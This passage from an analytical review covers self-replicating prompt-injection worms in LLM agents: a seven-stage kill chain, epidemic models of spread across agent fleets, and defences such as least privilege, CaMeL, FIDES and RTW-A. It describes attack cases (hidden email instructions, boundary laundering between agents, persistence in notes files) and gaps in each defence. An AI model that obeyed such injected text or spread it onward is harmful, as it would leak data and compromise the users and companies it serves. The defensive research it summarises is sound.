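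Brodt and colleagues call prompts that behave like malware promptware. They divide such attacks into seven stages, which they call a kill chain, after the security industry's name for the sequence of steps in an intrusion:

1. **Initial access:** the injected text enters the model's context.
2. **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something that its training or instructions tell it to refuse.
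3. **Reconnaissance:** the model searches its context for useful files, tools and other agents.
4. **Persistence:** the text survives in memory or in stored content that the application may retrieve later.
5. **Command and control:** the application keeps fetching new instructions that the attacker can change.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches further agents, users, applications or devices.
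7. **Actions on objective:** the attack causes the intended harm, such as stealing data, moving money or running code.

Attackers can skip or combine stages. For instance, the malicious email may not need privilege escalation, because the model already saves documents and messages colleagues.

Brodt and colleagues applied this scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They found lateral movement in none of the three cases from 2023, three of the 12 from 2024 and eight of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. In seven of these 11 cases, the attack moved on to other agents, applications or software projects. Their table classifies the other four as abuse of permissions. In one of those four, a calendar invitation led Google's assistant to operate smart-home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom.

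These figures show that text can spread between real products, but not how often attackers spread it, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. The rise since 2023 may partly reflect more researchers looking for such attacks. The paper also gives inconsistent totals for attacks with at least four stages: 15 in the introduction, 21 in the abstract and 22 in the summary table. No attack went beyond five stages.

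An egress allowlist can interfere most directly with command and control, because the agent has to fetch instructions from outside. Yet only two of the 36 attacks used prompts for this stage, and one of them fetched its commands from GitHub, which many companies would allow. The allowlist has no effect on a copy of an attack that one internal agent leaves for another. Brodt and colleagues found eight types of defence against the first two stages but only three against lateral movement: detecting text that copies itself, limiting each step to the tools it needs, and isolating sensitive data from the model.

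### What isolation and least privilege can limit

Isolation can limit what an injected prompt makes the agent do, even though the email's text still reaches the model's context. David C suggests judging the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The mail agent has no shell and can't log in to other machines, but an injected prompt can still make it misuse documents, messages, the notes file and the permitted sites.

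*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalises this reasoning as a test. The test assumes the model may behave in the worst possible way and compares the agent with a reference agent whose model never obeys untrusted content. The agent passes if an injection reveals only what the reference agent would also reveal. A defence can therefore pass even if the model follows injected instructions, as long as they extract no additional data.

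Some researchers argue that established security practice can deal with the problem. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that developers should apply principles that have guided secure design for five decades. One is least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls it the foundational guideline for agents and recommends removing or reducing permissions when each task ends. In this view, the malicious email succeeds because the company gave the mail agent too much access.

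David C endorses a strict version of this idea, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A supplier can't search the company's drive or give orders to its purchasing agent, so the mail agent couldn't either while the supplier's email was in its context. The attack would gain nothing, but the agent also couldn't look up the contract after an honest email about a late delivery, which is part of its job.

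An administrator sets ordinary permissions in advance, and they stay the same whatever the agent reads. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* tested such permissions against a self-replicating prompt in one agent framework. Disabling messaging stopped the prompt from spreading but not from surviving in the agent's files, and disabling file writing did the reverse. Only minimal permissions prevented both, but they also stopped the agent from doing its legitimate work. The paper does not name the framework and reports only whether each attack worked, not how often. Still, the result fits the mail agent, which needs the same abilities as a self-replicating prompt, writing documents and sending messages.

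*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that least privilege is necessary but must be combined with defences that separate instructions from data. Least privilege is also harder to apply to agents than to conventional software. An administrator can usually list the access a conventional program needs, but one language model can perform many functions, and agents typically have access to all their tools whatever the task.

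Least privilege works well when an agent's job requires few of the actions that an attack would use. The example company could get closer to this by having its mail agent write to a folder that no other agent searches. An employee would have to check finished documents for hidden text before moving them to the shared drive. The company would also need to limit what the mail agent can send to purchasing, perhaps to a form with fields for the order number and the new delivery date.

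## What epidemic models say a control must achieve

A control can let some copies of a self-replicating prompt through and still end an outbreak, as long as the company cleans up infected agents faster than they infect others. Epidemiologists have simple equations for this balance, which researchers have applied to conventional worms and to agents. A company that rarely resets its agents can use these equations to estimate how much a filter must block.

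### A model with three numbers

Divide time into cycles, where a cycle is one round in which agents wake up, read messages and act. The model needs three numbers:

- $k$, the number of other agents an infected agent contacts per cycle
- $p$, the chance that one contact infects a clean agent
- $g$, the share of infected agents that somebody cleans per cycle, for instance by restoring their files

A cleaned agent can catch the same prompt again, because restoring its files doesn't make its language model more resistant. Epidemiologists describe this kind of reinfection with a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model. The model fits self-replicating prompts better than worms that exploit server flaws, since a patched server can't catch the same worm twice.

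Early in an outbreak, almost every contact reaches a clean agent. Suppose there are 100 infected agents, with $k = 5$, $p = 0.63$ and $g = 0.05$. In one cycle they infect 315 others, bringing the total to 415. Cleaning then removes 5% of those, leaving about 394. In general, each cycle multiplies the number of infected agents by $(1 + kp)(1 - g)$.

Growth slows later, as more contacts reach agents that already carry the prompt. To project a whole outbreak, *AgentWorm* converts the numbers per cycle into continuous rates of growth and recovery:

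$$\beta = \ln(1 + kp), \qquad \gamma = -\ln(1 - g)$$

The infected share of the population, $i$, then changes as

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \beta i(1 - i) - \gamma i$$

The first term is new infections, which become rarer as the clean share $1 - i$ shrinks. The second is cleaning. The two balance when the infected share reaches

$$i^* = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

At that point the outbreak continues indefinitely, with operators cleaning agents as fast as others become infected. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\beta$, the two terms never balance above zero and the attack dies out. This happens when $\ln(1 + kp) < -\ln(1 - g)$, or equivalently when $(1 + kp)(1 - g) < 1$. Solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

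$$p < \frac{g}{k(1 - g)}$$

### The projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* assumes five contacts per cycle and a baseline cleaning rate of 5%, which it likens to occasional manual oversight. For the attack to die out, the success rate per contact, $p$, would have to fall below about 0.011, or one success in 95 contacts. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents every cycle, $p$ would only have to fall below 0.20. The average success rate in the paper's laboratory trials was 0.63.

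The table applies the equations to three contact rates. The lifetime infections column shows how many other agents one infected agent infects before somebody cleans it, while nearly all the others are still uninfected.

| Contacts per cycle ($k$) | Share cleaned per cycle ($g$) | $p$ must be below | Lifetime infections at $p = 0.63$ | Lasting infected share at $p = 0.63$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 12 | 90% |
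| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.63 | Dies out |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.011 | 60 | 96% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 51% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 600 | 99% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 32 | 80% |

*AgentWorm* projects how its attack would spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number the OpenClaw project reported as active in April 2026. At the baseline cleaning rate, between 95% and 97% of agents are infected in the long run for every language model tested, including the most resistant one, against which the attack had a success rate of 0.40. If half of infected agents are cleaned each cycle, the infected share falls to between 37% and 58%.

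With the least resistant language model, the infection approaches its ceiling within seven or eight cycles. Elsewhere the paper gives about five, which is too few for an outbreak that starts from one agent, because the number infected multiplies by at most 5.2 per cycle and could reach only about 3,800 after five.

These projections combine a measured $p$ with assumed values of $k$ and $g$, and the paper doesn't say how long a cycle lasts. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, the main limit on speed was the heartbeat interval, which is how often the harness wakes an agent for background work. If agents wake every 30 minutes and a company takes a week on average to find and clean an infected one, cleaning takes 336 cycles, so $g$ is about 0.003 and $p$ would have to fall below 0.0006. A cleaning rate of 5% per cycle would mean finding and cleaning an infected agent in ten hours on average, which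 is fast for occasional oversight.

### Why fewer than one new infection per cycle is not enough

*AgentWorm* labels $kp$ as $R_0$ on its graphs. Epidemiologists use that symbol for the number of infections one case causes over its whole infectious period in a fully susceptible population. But $kp$ counts the infections in a single cycle, and an infected agent stays infected for $1/g$ cycles on average, or 20 at the baseline. Leaving out new infections that operators clean within the same cycle, the lifetime number is

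$$R = \frac{kp(1 - g)}{g}$$

$R$ is below 1 exactly when $p$ is below the threshold derived above.

The difference is clearest when each agent contacts only one other per cycle. With $p = 0.63$, $kp$ is also 0.63, but at the baseline cleaning rate an infected agent infects about 12 others before operators clean it, and the outbreak settles at about 90% of the population. Reading $kp$ as $R_0$ would wrongly suggest that the outbreak dies out. It does die out if operators clean half of infected agents per cycle, as *AgentWorm*'s curves also show. At that rate, even a prompt that worked every time would only keep the number of infected agents steady, because the number would double each cycle and cleaning would then halve it.

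The label can also exaggerate the danger. The paper states that any $R_0$ above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak, but if operators cleaned 75% of infected agents per cycle, the outbreak would shrink with any $kp$ below 3. The paper also calculates $\beta/\gamma$, which does cross 1 at the threshold for a self-sustaining outbreak and ranges from 21 to 32 at the baseline.

In one setting, $kp$ is the lifetime number. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) models spread from one compromised agent as a branching process, in which each infected agent has a single round of $k$ contacts and the number it infects varies by chance. The average outbreak grows when $kp$ exceeds 1, but a particular outbreak may still die out early. With five contacts and $p = 0.3$, $kp$ is 1.5, and about 32% of outbreaks that start from one agent die out by chance. Raising $p$ to 0.63 reduces that share to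 less than 1%.

### What each control would have to achieve

Segmentation lowers $k$ by limiting which agents can message each other or open each other's files. At $p = 0.63$ and the baseline cleaning rate, segmentation alone would have to reduce contacts to about one every 12 cycles to end an outbreak. Few companies would deploy agents that communicate so rarely. Segmentation can also confine an outbreak, which a single value of $k$ doesn't capture. If no text can pass between two departments' agents, an outbreak in one can't reach the other, however fast it grows.

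Shared channels have the opposite effect. In the trading simulations that *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* examines, every agent reads every post on a common forum, so $k$ is the whole population minus one. A language model ten times as resistant therefore gives no advantage if the forum has ten times as many readers. By the paper's calculation, even the most resistant language model it compares crosses the epidemic threshold once more than ten agents share the forum.

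Filters lower $p$. If each agent has five contacts and 5% of infected agents are cleaned per cycle, a filter would have to stop more than 98% of the copies that would otherwise succeed. If half of infected agents are cleaned per cycle, it would have to stop about 68%. The attacker chooses the wording, so the filter has to perform this well on text written to get past it.

Resets raise $g$. With no filter and five contacts per cycle, operators would have to clean more than 76% of infected agents every cycle. They could do that only if software restored agents on a schedule, whether or not anybody suspected an infection.

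Each control can be weaker when the controls are combined. If a company allows two contacts per cycle and resets a fifth of its agents each cycle, the threshold for $p$ rises to 0.125, and the filter needs to stop about 80% of otherwise successful copies.

A sandbox that discards an agent's file writes removes persistence, so an infection ends with the session. This stopped the attack in *AgentWorm*'s tests because the attack had to write itself into the agent's configuration file before it could spread. Other prompts may not need to. The one in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* still spread by message when the agent couldn't write files. An agent that forwards a prompt before its session ends has one round of contacts, as in the branching process, so $kp$ must be below 1. With five contacts, $p$ must again be below 0.20. A company that relies on a sandbox would therefore still need to limit or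 filter messages.

### How fast a defence must react

The SIS model assumes that operators clean machines at a steady rate. Defenders can also wait until they detect a worm and then block it, and then the delay matters most. Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated this in *Internet Quarantine* (2003) for Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines running Microsoft's web server within 14 hours in July 2001. They assumed that nobody cleans an infected machine during the first day, because the real clean-up was slow. Most machines were not patched until 16 days after the outbreak.

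Moore and colleagues compared two defences. With address blocking, every clean machine starts ignoring each infected machine a fixed time after it is infected. With content filtering, every machine starts dropping traffic that matches the worm's signature a fixed time after the first infection. They called a defence completely effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

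Address blocking had to react to Code-Red in less than 20 minutes. The worm probed random internet addresses about ten times per second, and about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine needed about 20 minutes to find its first victim. A slower defence would block each machine only after it had infected another. Content filtering could take up to two hours, because one signature blocks every copy of the worm, including copies on machines nobody has identified yet.

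If a worm probes ten times as fast, the reaction time needed to keep infections to 10% falls to three minutes for address blocking and 18 minutes for content filtering. At 1,000 probes per second, even content filtering has to react within two minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that the response would have to be automatic.

The simulations above assumed that every machine on the internet took part. In a simulation where only the customer networks of 75% of the networks that make up the internet filtered Code-Red, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the 100 best-connected networks covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. However quickly those filters reacted, they could not keep a worm making 100 probes per second below 18% of vulnerable machines, because it spread along the remaining paths.

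A company can suspend an infected agent's account, which resembles address blocking, or send a new pattern to every filter, which resembles content filtering. Moore and colleagues noted that content filtering loses its advantage over address blocking if a worm changes its form for every machine, because each copy then needs its own signature. Self-replicating prompts can change in this way because language models reword what they pass on.

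An infected agent also needs to search less than Code-Red did, because its contacts are already in its address book or on a shared drive. With $k = 5$ and $p = 0.63$, it infects about three others in its first cycle. To prevent that, the company would have to suspend the agent before it next acts.

### Uneven contacts and infected files

The SIS model assumes uniform mixing, meaning any agent is equally likely to contact any other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) provides a way to check this assumption. In its simulations, people ask personal assistants to read and write files. The assistants can't message each other, so an injected instruction spreads only if an assistant stores it in memory and later writes it into a file that another assistant reads. Infected assistants also send their new files to the attacker's service, which restores the instruction's full wording. The largest tests ran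 30 assistants for up to 60 time steps, starting with three poisoned files.

Assistants infected early went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the language model. For those infected between steps 16 and 30, the number was already below 1, although the attack had reached only 28% to 43% of assistants by step 20. By the end of the runs, it had reached between 60% and 100%. Infections grew roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two steps, whereas the SIS equations would predict exponential growth at first. How often people shared infected files limited the spread. In smaller tests, an assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, but infected files made up only 18% to 55% of clean assistants' reads.

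Over half of the infected assistants infected nobody, and the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. These figures come from only three runs per language model, and one assistant that infected 19 others accounts for much of the highest estimate. The pattern also varied between models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others.

Uneven contacts can make an average value of $k$ misleading. Suppose 90% of agents have one contact per cycle and 10% have 41, with contacts running in both directions. The average is still five, but infection is much more likely to reach the well-connected agents, so an infected agent has about 34 contacts on average. At the baseline cleaning rate, $p$ would then have to fall below about 0.0016 instead of 0.011. A company could take advantage of the same imbalance by screening the most widely read documents first.

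The SIS model also leaves out persistent carriers, such as infected files that stay in use. In one run, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 steps, and 22 of the 30 infections traced back to it. In another, a chain of infections stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because its files were still in use. *Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that resetting an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end an outbreak, since the next infected file the assistant reads can reinfect it. A company that resets its mail agent every night but never checks the shared drive for infected files has a lower effective $g$ than its reset schedule suggests.

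### Agents that differ from each other

The equations also use the same $k$, $p$ and $g$ for every agent. *AgentWorm*'s average of 0.63 covers language models with success rates from 0.40 to 0.84, so a company that uses only one of them should use that model's rate. In a mixed population, testing each kind of agent separately can miss an outbreak. Suppose that, over its lifetime, an infected mail agent infects 0.6 other mail agents and 0.5 coding agents, and an infected coding agent infects 0.6 other coding agents and 0.5 mail agents. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, but each infected agent causes 1.1 infections in total, so the outbreak grows.

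Matsuoka works through a less symmetrical example with two kinds of agents. Each kind has a reproduction number below 1 by itself, but the combined number is 1.092. Isolation and persistence controls together reduce it to 0.381. The inputs are illustrative, so the example shows only that such an outbreak is possible. It suggests that companies should look closely at connections between different kinds of agents, such as the one from the mail agent to purchasing.

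### Repeated attempts

In the SIS model, an agent that resists a prompt in one cycle is no more likely to resist it in the next. *AgentWorm* allowed up to three attempts per trial, so its results can test this assumption. With the language model GLM-5, the first attempt succeeded in 48% of trials. If the attempts were independent, 86% of trials would have succeeded by the third, but only 56% did. All five language models fell at least ten percentage points short of the rate expected from independent attempts. The mix of easier and harder versions of the attack in the trials may explain part of the gap.

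The size an outbreak can reach depends on how susceptibility varies between agents. An average success rate of 0.63 could mean that an attack succeeds in 63% of contacts with every agent, or that it always succeeds against 63% of agents and never against the rest. An outbreak starts equally fast in both cases, but in the second it can't infect more than 63% of the population, whereas the SIS model predicts 96%.

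Agents with the same prompts or language model version may also fail together, according to *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies an epidemic model to agents that adopt harmful behaviour from each other. If a company runs 200 copies of one agent, a prompt that works on the first will probably work on most of the others. The paper recommends estimating the reproduction number for each deployment, because a benchmark that tests single steps doesn't measure it.

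### People who notice

A constant $g$ also assumes that people clean up at the same rate regardless of what they see. *AgentWorm* notes that people in a real channel might notice a strange request to change an agent's configuration and step in before the infection is complete. Ordinary conversation would also make the injected text less prominent in the agent's context. The paper therefore predicts that real outbreaks would spread more slowly than its tests suggest.

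People are more likely to notice an outbreak as it grows, because more agents send odd messages. Once they notice, the company can disconnect all its agents at once, a response that a model with a steady cleaning rate leaves out. But the outbreak may already be large by then. At *AgentWorm*'s average success rate and baseline cleaning rate, one infected agent in a large population becomes about 950 after five cycles, or two and a half hours if each cycle takes 30 minutes. A prompt that spreads through hidden text in ordinary documents is harder to notice, and any copies left in those documents could restart the outbreak when the agents come back online.

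## Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause, and what their proofs cover

A company that relies on a filter has to estimate how many copies of a self-replicating prompt the filter will stop, and the attacker can keep changing the wording. Some researchers instead assume that the model will follow injected instructions, and they use ordinary software to limit what happens next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. If a design achieves this, the chance $p$ that one contact infects a clean agent should fall to zero, whatever the attacker writes.

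### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest designs remove one of the abilities that an attack needs. In June 2025 Simon Willison gave his three conditions for data theft (untrusted content, private data and communication with the outside) the name "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

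- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than the last part of the trifecta. Saving a document to the example company's shared drive changes state even though no data leaves the company, so the rule also applies to a prompt that only spreads internally.

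The mail agent has all three properties. The company could remove A by letting the agent open mail only from trusted senders, but the malicious email came from a real supplier's account. The company could remove B by cutting off the agent's access to the drive's contracts. This would protect the prices, but the agent could still pass a self-replicating prompt to purchasing. Meta expects an injection to have no meaningful impact in this configuration and gives a test environment as an example, but that expectation holds only if no other agent reads what this one writes.

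For C, Meta suggests that an email assistant send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The purchasing agent would presumably count as a trusted recipient, so the company would need a person to check drafts to stop a worm.

The rule also applies to each session separately, but the mail agent's notes file carries text between sessions. A session in which the agent opens no mail can still begin with text a supplier wrote, so the company would have to count the notes file as untrusted input. Meta concedes that some background processes will be hard to fit into the rule because human approval is disruptive or ineffective there. A mail agent that works overnight is one such process.

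### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

The mail agent could keep all its abilities if the text of an email had no influence on which actions it takes. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output by a variable name, so it can pass the output on without reading it.

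Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a flaw in this pattern in 2025. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and malicious text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then sends the document as requested, but to the attacker.

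Their system, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds a check on the data. Suppose an employee asks the mail agent to read a supplier's latest email, save a note about the delay and tell purchasing the new date. The privileged model sees this request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
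email = latest_email(sender="Supplier A")
delay = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the order number and new delivery date", email)
note = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Summarise the reason for the delay", email)
save_document(folder="Deliveries", text=note)
message_purchasing(order=delay.order, date=delay.date)
```

CaMeL then carries out the program in these steps:

1. An interpreter runs each line and stores the result in a variable. The privileged model does not see the email.
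2. When the program asks for information from the email, the quarantined model extracts it in the format the program specifies.
3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The delivery date came from the email, so it inherits the email's labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that allows or denies the call according to the tool, its arguments and their labels.

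CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data rather than authorise anyone to use a file. A policy might allow the agent to send mail only when the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. If the address came from an email, the system could ask the user to approve it.

The malicious email's hidden instructions reach only the quarantined model. The program has no line that fills in a web form, and the quarantined model can't add one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined only by trusted information. Untrusted text can still affect which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the program messaged purchasing only about delays of more than a week, the supplier's email would determine whether it sent the message.

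The text can also alter the values that pass through the plan. It could supply a false delivery date, or make the quarantined model copy the hidden instructions into the note, which the program then saves to the shared drive. The mail agent would then have spread the prompt without obeying it. Another CaMeL agent reading the note would treat it as untrusted data, but an unprotected agent might follow the instructions. The company could prevent this with a policy against saving free text from outside mail. It could also have the plan extract only a date and an order number, which leave almost no room for an instruction.

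### Where CaMeL's guarantee stops

The guarantee requires that the quarantined model has no control over the plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that this condition rules out tasks in which the untrusted data specifies what to do, such as "Do whatever the supplier's email asks."

The interpreter can also miss indirect influence. Suppose the program sets a variable to "urgent" if the email mentions a strike and otherwise leaves it alone. The email affects the variable either way, but CaMeL may still label the variable as trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identified this flaw, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits it. Garby and colleagues also define a small formal language for describing agents and prove that, within it, changes to untrusted data cannot influence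 any value that a program tests and finds trusted.

CaMeL's policies have a different limit, because each one examines a single tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole program before it runs. They convert it into a map of every path it could take and test the map against rules such as

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{call send} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

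where $\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path". A rule can also concern order. The example company could forbid any message to purchasing after the agent has opened outside mail, for instance. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for handling security alerts, this checker caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result illustrates the difference and doesn't measure how often it matters. Facts that emerge only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, remain for CaMeL to check.

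### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. The last line of the program above sends values from the email to a second agent, the purchasing agent. If that line puts the values into a sentence, the purchasing agent's privileged model will treat the sentence as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next.

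The demonstration used three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get job applicants' details from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the notification agent received the planted text as part of its instructions and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the data out. None of the agents had policies, but a rule about trusted recipients would probably not have helped, because the outside address appeared to come from the notification agent's user.

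Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data, at least one request lets that data change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can pass tool results to each other as instructions.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction. The receiving agent's privileged model can refer to the data but never sees it. The data keeps its labels when it is sent, so the receiving agent can apply policies to it.

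To test this, they divided the tools in AgentDojo among several agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark that pairs office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded on average. With CaMeL in each agent, 0.2% succeeded, all through boundary laundering. No attacks succeeded with multi-CaMeL.

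Without CaMeL, most of the successful attacks were against two older models. Attacks worked 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. This test therefore shows little measurable benefit for the newest models, and the case for using CaMeL with them depends on attacks that have not yet been written. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the test's fixed attacks may be too weak to defeat GPT-5.5, and cite a large red-teaming exercise in which every frontier model sometimes failed.

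Multi-CaMeL's guarantee applies only when agents form a tree, with each taking instructions from a single parent. The example company's agents communicate as equals and through shared storage, two cases that Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to later work.

### FIDES and narrower agents

CaMeL's privileged model commits to a plan before it sees any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the model choose one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, but controls what the model can see.

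Each piece of data has a label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Combining data combines the labels. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read an email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a contract, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. Two basic policies use these labels. The first permits an action with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second permits a message only if all its recipients may read its contents. The second policy would stop the agent from entering contract prices in the supplier's web form unless the supplier is listed as a reader.

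When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, FIDES hides that data in a variable and shows the model the rest. The model might see an email's date but not its body. It can query a quarantined model about the body, or open the variable and read the body directly. Opening the variable makes the whole context untrusted, and the policies then block many later actions.

FIDES can also account for how much information an answer could carry. A yes-or-no answer to "Does this email report a delay?" may be false, but one bit can't contain an instruction. A policy can therefore let the agent act on such an answer while treating a free-text answer as dangerous. Costa and colleagues didn't use this feature in their AgentDojo tests because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

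In those tests, with the model GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policies off. With the policies on, the benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real injection.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that secret data can't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data. Preventing that too would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

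Both systems try to keep the agent general-purpose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so their design patterns restrict an agent to certain kinds of task. Under this approach, the company could replace the mail agent's free-text messages to purchasing with a short form. It would then need no interpreter or labels for that connection, but the agent could no longer tell purchasing anything the form leaves out.

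### RTW-A and text that returns later

CaMeL and FIDES mainly follow data through a single task, whereas a self-replicating prompt can wait in the notes file until the next morning. Zha and Wang designed RTW-A for this delay. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, where they also found that only minimal permissions stopped their own worm, they set out the pattern they want to break. In simplified notation, it is

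$$W_f \prec R_f \prec A$$

Here $f$ is a persistent carrier such as the notes file, and $\prec$ means "comes before". $W_f$ is a tainted write, which puts text influenced by an untrusted source into the carrier. $R_f$ is an exposed read, which brings the text back into a model's context. $A$ is a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent, running a command or writing to shared files. The three events can be weeks apart, so a filter that examines one exchange at a time may detect nothing unusual.

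RTW-A uses four mechanisms, each for a different kind of content:

- Administrators seal the files that define the agent's identity and policies. The agent can't change them, and updates need a signed release.
- For ordinary files, the runtime (the software that executes the agent's actions) refuses an exposed read after a tainted write while the agent still has its high-risk powers. A local program may still process the file if it returns only a limited result, such as an error code.
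- New memories go into a separate store that the agent doesn't load automatically. The runtime promotes one to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format and passes limits on source, scope, authority and lifetime. An order number with a new date could qualify, but a standing instruction could not.
- After the agent reads outside content that it can't avoid, such as an email, the runtime marks its context as contaminated and withdraws its high-risk powers.

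The rule for ordinary files has a compact form. If someone lists every exposed read and tainted write of a file in order, the list must match

$$R_f^{*}\, W_f^{*}$$

which means any number of reads followed by any number of writes. A read after a write breaks the pattern.

According to Theorem 1, under these rules no attacker-controlled content can complete the chain of write, read and action through any sequence of agents or carriers. The proof covers the two ways malicious text can reach a model. If the text comes from a carrier that is already tainted, the runtime refuses the read. If it comes from outside for the first time, the runtime allows the read but then refuses every high-risk action. Anything the contaminated model writes counts as tainted, so a later read of it falls under one of the same two cases.

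### Testing the theorem's premises

The proof is short because the rules forbid the steps the chain requires. Its practical value depends on whether a real system can enforce the rules without exception.

The runtime has to observe every exposed read and every high-risk action. This is difficult when an agent has a shell, because the agent can run a command that opens a file and returns the contents as output. Zha and Wang acknowledge that where agents have direct access to files, the operating system or container would have to enforce the rules. An agent on a framework without RTW-A can still be infected by the worm, although a protected agent would treat its messages as untrusted.

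Taint labels must also survive restarts, renaming and copying. RTW-A treats files of unknown origin as untrusted from the start, including anything downloaded, synchronised or supplied by a user. That would cover nearly everything on the example company's shared drive. The company could mark existing documents as clean, but the theorem doesn't protect it if one of them already contains an injected instruction.

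If labels were never removed, the agent could do very little. RTW-A lets outside mechanisms remove them, including format checks, digital signatures and a person's approval, but the model can't clear its own output. But if an employee approves a document without noticing hidden text in it, the document counts as clean and the theorem no longer applies to it.

The proof also assumes a stricter version of the fourth mechanism than the design requires. In the proof, the runtime denies every high-risk action in a contaminated context, but the design lets it ask for approval instead. If it asks, the guarantee is only as reliable as the person who approves.

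Zha and Wang report that RTW-A blocked all their demonstrated attacks without disrupting legitimate work. They tested it on only one of the three frameworks they had attacked, and they give no number of trials or rate of completed tasks. They withheld their measurements of delay while they coordinated disclosure with the frameworks' maintainers. The definitions suggest that once the mail agent opened an outside email, it would need approval for its main duties, saving documents to the shared drive and writing to purchasing, until its context was reset. It could still summarise the message.

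### How much useful work is lost

The most common objection to such designs is that they achieve safety by making agents useless. According to published figures, the designs do make agents substantially less useful, but the loss is smaller for stronger models.

| Design | Policies | Model | Benchmark | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | On | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 50%, against 84% for an unprotected agent |
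| CaMeL | On | Claude Haiku 4.5 | AgentDojo | 51%, with no unprotected agent for comparison |
| CaMeL in each agent | Off | Average of five models | AssetOpsBench | 21.6 points fewer than without CaMeL |
| CaMeL in each agent | Off | GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 | AssetOpsBench | 13.4 points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL | Off | Average of five models | AssetOpsBench | 24.8 points fewer |
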